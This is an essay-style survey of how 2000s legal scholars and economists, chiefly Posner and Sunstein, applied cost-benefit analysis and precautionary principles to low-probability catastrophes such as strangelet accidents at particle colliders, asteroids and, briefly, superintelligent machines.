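# Law-and-economics analyses of low-probability technological catastrophe in the 2000s

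## The scholars, the question and the basic tools

In the 2000s a small group of American legal scholars and economists asked how a government should treat scientific work that has a tiny or unknown chance of causing a runaway disaster. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor there, led the discussion. Their main test case was the particle collider, a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Physicists had considered whether such a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange quark matter. If it were stable and negatively charged, a strangelet might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until the whole Earth had become a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely. Posner and Sunstein asked how low the probability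 had to be for the risk to be acceptable, and how anyone could determine that threshold.

They came to the problem from law and economics, a school of legal scholarship that uses economic reasoning to predict the effects of legal rules and judge whether the rules are worth having. As Stone (2005) explained in *Anti-Prognostication*, a note on Posner's first book about catastrophe, followers of the school want regulation to promote efficiency, so they evaluate laws and policies with cost-benefit analysis. They add up each policy's gains and losses in money and prefer the policy with the largest net gain. Sunstein also liked the method because, he argued, people misjudge danger in predictable ways, such as focusing on a measure's benefits and overlooking its costs, and a written tally corrects some of those mistakes.

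By then, American regulators had little choice about using cost-benefit analysis. In 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291 (Reagan Library), which forbade agencies to regulate "unless the potential benefits to society from the regulation outweigh the potential costs". President Clinton's 1993 replacement, Executive Order 12866, required only that the benefits "justify" the costs. Under that order, agencies send an assessment of each significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House (Congressional Research Service, *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*). Sunstein ran that office from 2009 to 2012, and a presidential order of January 2011 (Federal Register) reaffirmed the 1993 principles during his time there. In *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation*, Hahn and Sunstein complained that after two decades many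 agencies still gave no adequate account of either costs or benefits. The orders also covered only regulations, so neither required a national laboratory to weigh the costs and benefits of switching on a new machine.

### The basic tools

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Posner's favourite illustration was the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a wave that kills 250,000 people comes once a century on average, Posner wrote in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year, which a government can compare with the yearly cost of protection. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons in the warning signs (tremors, then a sudden retreat of the sea) would probably be worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but he thought it would probably not be worth the cost outside the most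 vulnerable areas, because residents would bear that cost every year to avoid a wave that comes about once a century.

Accident law had used the same product, probability times loss, for decades. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge was at fault for leaving it unattended in New York Harbor, where it had broken loose, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo. Under Hand's formula, an owner is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L (B < PL). Suppose a watchman costs $300, an unattended barge has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking loose, and the damage would come to $50,000. The expected loss is $500, so an owner who doesn't hire the watchman is negligent, assuming the watchman would remove the whole danger. If he would only halve it, hiring him would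 reduce the expected loss by $250, which is less than he costs, and the owner would not be negligent. Courts apply the Hand rule after an accident, when a plaintiff has sued, but Posner used the same arithmetic to assess in advance accidents that might leave no plaintiffs or courts.

Analysts must put a price on deaths before they can include them in such a sum. The value of a statistical life is what people pay, or accept, for a small change in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $60 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $6 million to prevent the one death that the risk would cause among them on average. This does not imply that any of them would accept death for $6 million. Posner's example, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), uses $70, which gives $7 million, the median estimate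 for American workers in their prime. Most of the studies behind that estimate dealt with risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and Posner warned that it may not hold for much smaller risks.

Arsenic in drinking water shows how the tools apply to an ordinary risk. Sunstein reported in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. At $6 million a life, six lives are worth $36 million and 100 are worth $600 million, so the benefits could fall well below the cost or far exceed it. The break-even point is about 33 lives a year.

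Economists distinguish risk, where analysts know the probabilities or can estimate them, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave an example in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a 2005 review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove where they would once have flown. Driving was much more dangerous by the historical figures for deaths per mile, and a traveller who trusted those figures faced a risk. But a traveller could also reasonably believe that the old figures no longer applied to aviation, and would then face uncertainty. Posner treated asteroid strikes as a risk, since enough of them have happened to give a yearly rate, but he thought that nobody could assign a probability to abrupt global warming. Fischhoff considered this the weakest part of Posner's case, because he questioned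 how anyone could know that society is doing too little about these dangers if nobody knows how big they are.

The precautionary principle is the best-known response to risks whose probabilities are unknown. It is a family of rules, all of which hold that lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection. Sunstein divided them into weak and strong forms. His example of the weak form is the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The strong form, as in the Wingspread Declaration that environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes much further. It drops the limit to serious or irreversible damage and would have the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", bear the burden of proof.

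Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a government may order safeguards for a collider although nobody has shown that strangelets exist. Under the strong form, the laboratory must show that the collider is safe before starting it, and physicists who favour large colliders admit that they cannot rule out every doomsday scenario. Sunstein did not object to the weak form, but he thought the strong form gave no guidance because bans and delays also carry risks. For example, a government that requires long tests of every new medicine protects some patients, but others die waiting.

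### Why the subject arose when it did

These tools all existed before 2000, but scholars now had more cases to apply them to. In the summer of 1999, newspapers reported the suggestion that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then nearly complete at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked a committee of physicists under Robert Jaffe to assess the danger. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, made their own assessment, and both groups found the risk very small. RHIC began operating in 2000. Posner later pointed out that Jaffe's committee had not carried out a cost-benefit analysis. CERN was already building a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would raise the same question again.

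In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would enable small groups to cause mass destruction, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. The attacks of September 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, made it easier to imagine small groups attempting destruction on a large scale. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Posner took his description of the strangelet from Rees's book, which was published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States.

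Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* had just appeared when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck in December 2004. The tsunami gave him an example his readers had seen, though it did not threaten human survival. He asked why no government had taken cheap precautions that would have saved many people, and his answers apply nearly as well to particle colliders. A once-in-a-century event has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening in any given decade, so a politician with a short term can expect to have left office by then. Officials have too many matters to deal with and ignore whatever falls below some threshold. Small and poor countries wait for large, rich ones to pay, and the rich ones hold back so as not to encourage them. At a March 2005 seminar, which the research institute Resources for the Future wrote up as *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner added what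 he called an "imagination cost": some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the 2004 book, Posner also complained that his own profession, the law, was contributing little to the control of such dangers, and that the social sciences were contributing hardly more, apart from the economists who worked on global warming. The book was his attempt to begin that work. Parson's long review, *The Big One* (2007), summarized the book in four claims: these risks are likely enough to deserve serious study, they get too little attention, a simple framework of cost-benefit analysis can handle them even where the estimates are little better than guesses, and the framework shows that governments should do substantially more. Parson found the practical conclusions persuasive but the framework thin, because in his reading each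 conclusion rested on arguments devised for that one hazard. Posner restated the approach in the 2006 article and again in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), his chapter in the volume by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

Sunstein started instead from the precautionary principle and asked which parts of it were worth keeping. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed replacing it with attention to costs and benefits, plus a narrow rule for the gravest dangers. He developed that rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) and the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

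Three later authors each took up part of the problem. Jason Matheny, in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007), asked what it would cost to save lives by preventing extinction if future generations count. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change that, under certain assumptions, extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. In "The Black Hole Case," published the same year, the law professor Eric Johnson considered how a judge should handle a request for an injunction against the LHC to prevent the end of the world.

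### Two meanings of "catastrophe"

Posner and Sunstein used the word "catastrophe" for disasters of very different sizes. In his 2004 book, Posner meant threats to the survival of the human race. A reviewer quoted by the blog Isegoria in *Apocalypse When?* (2005) observed that on this scale the attacks of 11 September count as a "minor" disaster. Sunstein meant disasters that kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Bostrom and Cirkovic set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) noted in a review of their book. The 2004 tsunami was therefore a catastrophe by Sunstein's definition, but not by Posner's or by Bostrom and Cirkovic's. Posner later used the word more loosely. In *The Japanese Catastrophe* (2011), a comment on that year's earthquake, he applied it to any "very large loss" of very low probability.

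A million deaths valued at $6 million each make a loss of $6 trillion. Agencies already do this kind of calculation, and the survivors can rebuild and learn from what went wrong. Extinction leaves no survivors and also prevents every later generation from existing, a loss that no study of wages or smoke alarms has measured. An argument that works for a catastrophe with survivors may therefore fail for extinction.

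### The order of the analysis

Neither man laid out his method as a procedure, but put together their writings imply one:

1. Choose the hazards. Posner's candidates ran from asteroids to superintelligent machines (machines that far exceed human intelligence across most fields), and he analysed only a few of them closely.
2. Estimate the probability of the accident, usually without a single past case to count.
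3. Put a price on the loss, which for extinction means stretching the value of a statistical life well beyond the risks for which economists have measured it.
4. Mark down the losses that fall on later generations by a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future gain or loss counts for less than one today. At 5%, a loss of $105 next year counts as $100 now.
5. Multiply probability by loss and compare the result with what the research is worth. Where the probability is missing, work backwards from what the government already spends on prevention to the probability that the spending implies, which Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis.
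6. If no number deserves trust, or if the worst outcomes overwhelm the sum, pick another rule. One candidate is maximin, which tells the decision-maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.
7. Decide who may stop the research: the scientists themselves, a regulator, a legislature or a court.

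## Choosing which hazards to analyse, and why superintelligent machines were set aside

The first chapter of Posner's *Catastrophe* surveys threats to the human race and sorts them by cause into four classes: natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional catastrophes. (These are the headings in the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's.) A collider accident and global warming would both be unintended, but they fall into different classes because the accident would result from an experiment, while global warming results from ordinary production, mainly the burning of coal and oil. Posner then chose one hazard from each class for close analysis.

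| Class | Hazard analysed closely | Others that he described |
|---|---|---|
| Natural catastrophes | Asteroid impacts | Pandemics, earthquakes, volcanoes |
| Scientific accidents | A strangelet accident in a particle collider | Self-replicating nanomachines, superintelligent machines |
| Other unintended man-made catastrophes | Abrupt climate change | Ozone depletion, loss of biodiversity |
| Intentional catastrophes | Bioterrorism | Nuclear winter (cooling caused by the smoke of burning cities) |

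According to Parson, Posner dismissed most of the others as either too small or too remote. He thought earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity were too small to count as true catastrophes. Nanomachines and superintelligent machines could cause large enough catastrophes, but they would not become real threats without decades of scientific advance.

The test of size follows from Posner's definition of a catastrophe as a threat to human survival. Earthquakes fail it because even one that kills hundreds of thousands of people could not kill everyone. An asteroid 10 kilometres across could kill most or all of the human race, although one that large arrives only once every 50 to 100 million years. The expected death toll from asteroids of all sizes is 1,000 to 10,000 people a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts.

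Posner also applied the test within a single hazard, climate change. Scientists at the time projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100, and he judged gradual warming in this range too small a danger to justify the cost of stopping it. He worried instead about a sudden change, such as the loss of a continental ice sheet or the shutdown of the ocean circulation that keeps western Europe mild. Parson was not persuaded, because the top of the projected range is about as large as the difference between an ice age and today's climate. Deciding what was "big enough" therefore took much judgement, even for the best-studied hazard on the list.

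The four classes help ensure that a survey leaves nothing out, but they are little help in assessing a hazard. Posner made a similar point in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he called it arbitrary to treat man-made environmental disasters separately from natural ones, because both raise much the same analytical issues. An asteroid strike would itself change the climate abruptly. The cause does matter for timing, however, because asteroids have always been a danger, at a roughly constant rate, whereas a machine is no danger until someone can build it. A hazard can therefore be set aside as too far in the future only if it is man-made.

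Of the four hazards he selected, only asteroid impacts had known probabilities, so that was not his criterion. The collider had other advantages as a test case, since it was a single machine with a known owner (the US Department of Energy), budget and starting date. Superintelligent machines had none of these in 2004, so an analyst would have had to guess what the project was as well as how dangerous it might be.

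Choosing hazards one at a time also has a drawback, because small risks add up. Fischhoff's review in Issues in Science and Technology gave road travel as an example. About one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. Posner complained that people ignore catastrophic risks collectively as well as individually. A short list of hazards can encourage the same mistake if readers forget what the analyst left out.

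### What Posner wrote about the machines

In his best-known sentence on the subject, Posner wrote that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". He added that they might use mind control to prevent revolt, as in *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Rosen's review *Risky Business* (2004) and Mises Daily's review *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) both quote the sentence. The nanomachines would be tiny devices that copy themselves using whatever surrounds them. "Omnivorous" ones might consume every living thing and leave the Earth's surface covered in "gray goo".

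Reviewers differed about how seriously Posner meant these scenarios. The reviewer in Mises Daily reported that Posner wanted readers to be seriously concerned about the nanomachines and was also disturbed by the robots. Parson wrote that Posner quickly dismissed both, but discussed them long enough to show a fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction. Joseph St. Cyr (2006), in a review also titled *Catastrophe*, described the passage on artificial intelligence more soberly, as a warning about failures of robots or computers. Labyrinth Books' description of the book lists "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the possibilities that deserve serious thought, while the publisher's description of the 2006 paperback lists the nanomachines but not the robots.

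These accounts are compatible if Posner thought the machines were a possible and grave danger but had nothing to calculate. The policies the Mises Daily reviewer attributed to him, from more money for NASA to an international environmental agency, all concern the four hazards he kept for analysis.

Posner's use of science fiction probably made superintelligent machines easier to dismiss, especially for readers who met them mainly through the plot of a film. According to the same reviewer, he blamed science fiction for making people think of catastrophes as mere stories, yet drew on it throughout the book and gave *The Matrix* considerable attention. Rosen, who listed the robots and the gray goo among Posner's examples, complained that "a peculiar unreality" ran through the book.

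Posner was also inconsistent about how far off the nanomachines were. On page 117 he wrote that "primitive nanotech assemblers have been built" and referred readers to his first chapter. An assembler is a device that would build objects molecule by molecule, and the gray goo scenario requires one that can copy itself. Peter McCluskey (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on his blog Bayesian Investor, found nothing in the first chapter to support the claim and thought it false. If true, the claim would have weakened the case for treating nanomachines as a matter for later decades.

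Elsewhere in the book, Posner weighed the results of very advanced technology despite their distance in time. The economist David Friedman had suggested that rapid scientific progress might turn people into more or less immortal "near-gods". On pages 148 and 149 (quoted in part on a page of quotations titled *Richard Posner*), Posner called this "a dubious plus" and certainly a smaller benefit than extinction would be a harm. He added that the change could itself count as a form of extinction because a near-god would have so little in common with a person, just as we think of early hominids as having died out rather than as having become us. Posner had no probability or date for Friedman's outcome but still compared its value with the harm of extinction, and he could have done at least that much for superintelligent machines.

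### The rest of the literature

He had little other scholarship to draw on. In 2009, Baum listed recent work on global catastrophes by only five authors: Leslie, Rees, Posner, Matheny and Sunstein. In *The Future of Humanity*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risks, by which he meant disasters that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of the books was Posner's, and the paper was Bostrom's own. Even less had been written about the risks of AI. The chapter on AI in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume said that, as of January 2006, there were no major works on the subject to cite.

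Most existing mentions are very short. In his foreword to that volume, Rees expected biological and computer-based threats from small groups within ten or twenty years and put superintelligent machines among the questions for later in the century. He wrote that such a machine might be the last invention that humans need ever make, and that readers should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. Weitzman's paper on climate change listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but did not analyse them. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* dealt mainly with terrorism and climate change.

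Bostrom went further than the lawyers and economists, writing that superintelligent machines might be built and that what they did could determine whether humanity had a future. He also saw a large benefit, since such machines would surpass people in scientific analysis, strategy and invention, and so might help with other dangers. But his essay was a general survey of the future, and he did not attempt a cost-benefit analysis.

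In his January 2005 review, McCluskey praised Posner's argument that people do too little about improbable disasters, but was disappointed by how little attention the book gave to AI. He guessed that this was because Posner's expertise lay in law and economics, while AI was "more of an engineering problem that is unlikely to be solved by better laws".

This explanation is incomplete, because asteroid defence is also an engineering problem, and Posner gave it a great deal of space. An economist can assess whether a government spends enough on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, and can ask the same about research on controlling machines. McCluskey's guess is more plausible if the difficulty was ignorance. Engineers could outline how to push an asteroid off its course, which gave Posner something to price, but nobody could give him a comparable outline for controlling a superintelligent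 machine.

### Distance in time as a test

There is a reasonable case for setting aside hazards that lie decades away. An asteroid could strike next year, so every year without a defence carries an expected loss, whereas a machine that nobody yet knows how to build will do no damage next year. Posner argued similarly about climate change. He thought abrupt warming justified action now because it "could happen at any time". But if the disastrous effects lay at least fifty years off, he thought it made sense to avoid heavy costs and wait for science to find a cheap solution. Waiting also means that later officials will know more about the danger and how best to respond.

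This argument about the climate applies poorly to machines. Research on clean energy brings a solution closer without adding to the danger, whereas research on AI brings the danger closer and may or may not produce the means of control. A government that waits for the science therefore has no assurance that the means of control will arrive before the danger.

The time needed for preparation matters as much as the time until the threat arrives. Posner noted that costs "tend to be inverse to time", so an asteroid defence built in one year would cost far more than one built in ten, because the government would have to pull workers and capital out of other projects quickly. Suppose a dangerous machine is forty years away. The government can wait thirty years if preparation takes ten, but only five if preparation takes thirty-five. In the second case, if the machine arrives fifteen years earlier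 than forecast, the government should have started ten years ago. A hazard forty years away can therefore be more urgent than one twenty years away that takes only five years to prepare for.

Officials may also get little warning of superintelligence. Astronomers who map asteroid orbits can expect years of notice before a large impact. But Bostrom thought that once AI matched the human mind in general reasoning, superintelligence would probably follow swiftly, and Rees expected some technologies to develop "with runaway speed". Both passages are brief and offer little argument. If they were right, officials who put off preparing until the danger was plainly near would lose most of the time the forecast seemed to give them.

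Delay can also make control harder. The reasons appear in St. Cyr's summary of Posner's second chapter, though Posner was explaining why governments neglect existing hazards. Politicians who criticise nuclear power offend a large industry and may lose campaign money. Scientists and inventors hesitate to reveal remote dangers because such fears can hold back their work and careers. A technology that does not yet exist has no industry to defend it, so an early rule meets less resistance. But the people writing such a rule know the least about what they are regulating, and may restrict harmless work while missing whatever turns out to be dangerous.

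In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that science and technology were advancing "at breakneck speed" and that the cumulative risk would be greater in several decades. He took modest comfort in this because it meant that "there is time to prepare" against "the truly terrifying dangers that loom ahead", but he added that preparation had to begin.

Read with the first chapter, this is an argument for early work on the kind of hazard he had dropped. His answer was to build general capacity through lawyers and judges who were comfortable with scientific questions, and through a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, which could later have studied superintelligent machines. That is a fair defence of leaving the machines out of the calculations, but a less convincing reason to postpone all study of them, because nobody can know whether there is still time to prepare without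 first estimating how long preparation will take.

How much early action makes sense depends on what it requires giving up. Posner's case for waiting fully applies to a ban on AI research in 2004, which would have given up large benefits to avoid a danger that nobody could date or describe well. But paying a few researchers to study how such machines might be controlled, and what signs would show that they were getting close, would have cost very little, so the decades that Posner expected to pass were a poor reason to put off that work.

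## Estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened

Analysts can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking orbits. No collider has ever caused the kind of accident people feared, so physicists reasoned from theory and from similar collisions in nature. They obtained upper limits on the probability, which readers could easily mistake for the probability itself.

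### How a strangelet would destroy the Earth

The public scare began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking about black holes at RHIC, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek dismissed the black holes. Then, "apparently as an afterthought", according to Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he called the production of strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a disaster "not plausible", but a surge of media inquiries followed, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Wilczek then served on Jaffe's committee at Brookhaven, with Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss.

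Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks might still be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A nucleus could not easily turn into such matter by itself, because dozens of its quarks would have to change at once, but a strangelet that already existed could grow step by step. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster:

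1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
4. The stable form has a negative charge.

The fourth condition matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb some of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb the next nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram the strangelet would be heavy enough to fall to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths it would be wider than an atom and would no longer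 need a negative charge to keep growing. Jaffe and colleagues suggested ways the growth might stop, such as the released energy breaking the strangelet apart, but they knew of nothing certain to stop it, so the case for safety depended on the first strangelet never forming.

They considered each of the four conditions unlikely. Nobody had found stable strange matter, surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and theory strongly favoured a positive charge. A heavy-ion collision is also so hot that making a strangelet in one has been compared to "producing an ice cube in a furnace". Using a model fitted to earlier experiments, they estimated that a typical negative strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, which gives a probability of 2 × 10^-35. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008)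 recounts that Sandweiss had led a search at an older Brookhaven accelerator and found no strangelets, and that a search at CERN found none either. But those experiments covered far too few collisions to settle the matter, so the estimate of 2 × 10^-35 still depends on the accuracy of the model.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles that travel through space at close to the speed of light. They have been striking one another and everything else for billions of years, so if a kind of collision were dangerous, some of its natural equivalents should already have caused visible damage. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 against another feared accident, in which a collision shifts empty space into a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. They estimated that there had been about 10^47 natural collisions comparable to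 RHIC's whose effects would have reached us by now.

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon to estimate the risk from strangelets, because it has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich soil. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10^28 times at or above the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon has not become strange matter.

This argument has a loophole. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon drives the debris forward, and a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. So the Moon might have survived because any strangelets made there broke up before they could grow, while a slow one made at RHIC could settle into a magnet and start to grow.

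Jaffe and colleagues thought it very unlikely that collisions would make only strangelets that move slowly relative to the collision's centre of mass. To allow for this possibility, they divided the number of useful lunar collisions by a million. If only nuclei as heavy as gold can make a strangelet, for example, the Moon has had about 10^23 suitable collisions, which the correction reduces to 10^17. If none was dangerous, the chance of disaster per collision is probably below about 1 in 10^17, which gives a limit of about 2 in a million for RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions.

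Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions without the loophole, and found them in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until it collapsed into new stars, which they would then consume in explosions much like supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets increased that number by half, so fewer than one collision in 10^19 makes a slow strangelet. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, RHIC's chance of making one is less than 1 in 500 million a year.

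| Assessment | Collisions that could make a dangerous strangelet | Upper limit, ten-year run | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, case I | Iron nuclei, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion |
| Case II | Iron nuclei, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Case III | Only nuclei as heavy as gold, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
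| Case IV | Only nuclei as heavy as gold, and only at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Dar and colleagues, main case | As in case IV, with every strangelet made nearly at rest | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Dar and colleagues, slow case | As above, but a star takes 100 times as long to consume as the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

Parson reports the CERN limit as 1 in 500 million a year, which agrees with the paper by Dar and colleagues. He gives the Brookhaven limit as 1 in 500,000 a year, but that is the case III limit for the whole ten-year run, equivalent to 1 in 5 million a year. Anyone who needs an annual probability, as Posner did for his cost-benefit calculation, would overstate the Brookhaven limit tenfold by using Parson's figure.

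The choice of assumptions matters far more than this slip. Jaffe and colleagues took case I most seriously, because they expected lower energies to favour strangelets and thought iron heavy enough. Between case I and case II the limit weakens by a factor of 500,000, and in case IV it disappears. The supernova argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to stop in a magnet yet decay long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that a determined pessimist could escape every limit based purely on observation, and they relied in the end on the theoretical reasons why strangelets should not form. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) and agreed that they did not affect the theoretical reasons.

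### Kent's objection to the limits

Kent's longer critique, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), distinguished an upper limit on a risk from an estimate of it. Dar and colleagues showed that a risk above a certain size would have left traces that astronomers do not see, but the true risk could be anything below that size. Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory was right. Still, anyone who offers only the limit as reassurance should be willing to proceed even if the risk were that high.

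Kent found the limits far too weak by that test. A chance of 1 in 50 million of killing 6 billion people is an expected loss of 120 lives, and the Brookhaven limit of 1 in 100,000 allows an expected loss of 60,000. He doubted that the government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But this is the ordinary calculation of expected loss, and it shows how large a loss the limit does not rule out. It would be misleading only if someone presented 120 deaths as a forecast.

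Kent compared this with British rules on nuclear waste, which call for further precautions until the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people falls below 1 in a million. For an accident that would kill 6 billion people, keeping the expected loss equally low requires a yearly risk below about 1 in 10^15. The main CERN limit is 2 million times higher. Kent conceded that the comparison leaves out the benefits of the research, which might justify a larger risk. But that would be an argument for accepting the risk, whereas the laboratories had presented it as negligible.

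Kent also found plain errors. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, a run of that length has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. The lunar limits should also each be about three times weaker. They correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have produced one dangerous strangelet on average, but at that rate it would still have had a 37% chance (1/e) of producing none. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three.

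After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said that it had not tried to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response, but he was troubled that the government had approved the machine partly on the basis of the first version of the committee's report, which was still on Brookhaven's website in April 2003.

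An older case shows how a number can gain authority without being calculated. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no probability in the technical report, only physical reasons why the reaction would not spread. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

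### Evidence from survivors

Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that this undermines any argument that such catastrophes are rare because the Earth has survived so long. Even if natural disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, the remaining observers would all live in places that had escaped by luck and see a long, safe past.

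One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old. The supernova argument used by Dar and colleagues already takes this approach, because people could survive and observe the explosion of a distant star. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence, because its violent conversion might well have killed everyone on Earth.

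Seeing that other parts of the universe are intact doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare, because the destruction would travel at the speed of light and reach us at the same moment as the sight of it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that the average time between disasters is more than 1.1 billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's finding that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, and calculated an upper limit on the accelerator risk of 1 in 10^12 a year.

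Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If disasters can strike a planet only after it forms, a late planet has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as an early one, so its formation date cannot be used to infer how often disasters happen. The inference works only for disasters that would also have ruined the region before the planet formed. Decaying space plausibly would have done so, but strangelets and black holes would not. Kent also rejected the factor of 1,000, because on the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions the factor is only 10. These objections remove the support for 1 in 10^12 as a general limit, but they leave the evidence from other planets and old stars intact.

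### The LHC and the changing case against black holes

The supernova argument was much less reassuring for CERN's own machine, the LHC. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin for its collisions between lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy, would be some 50,000 times smaller. That puts the limit near 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding stronger arguments. The official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), later drew on results from RHIC. The particles produced there fitted a simple model based on temperature and density, in which the LHC would make strangelets even less often than RHIC, if they exist at all.

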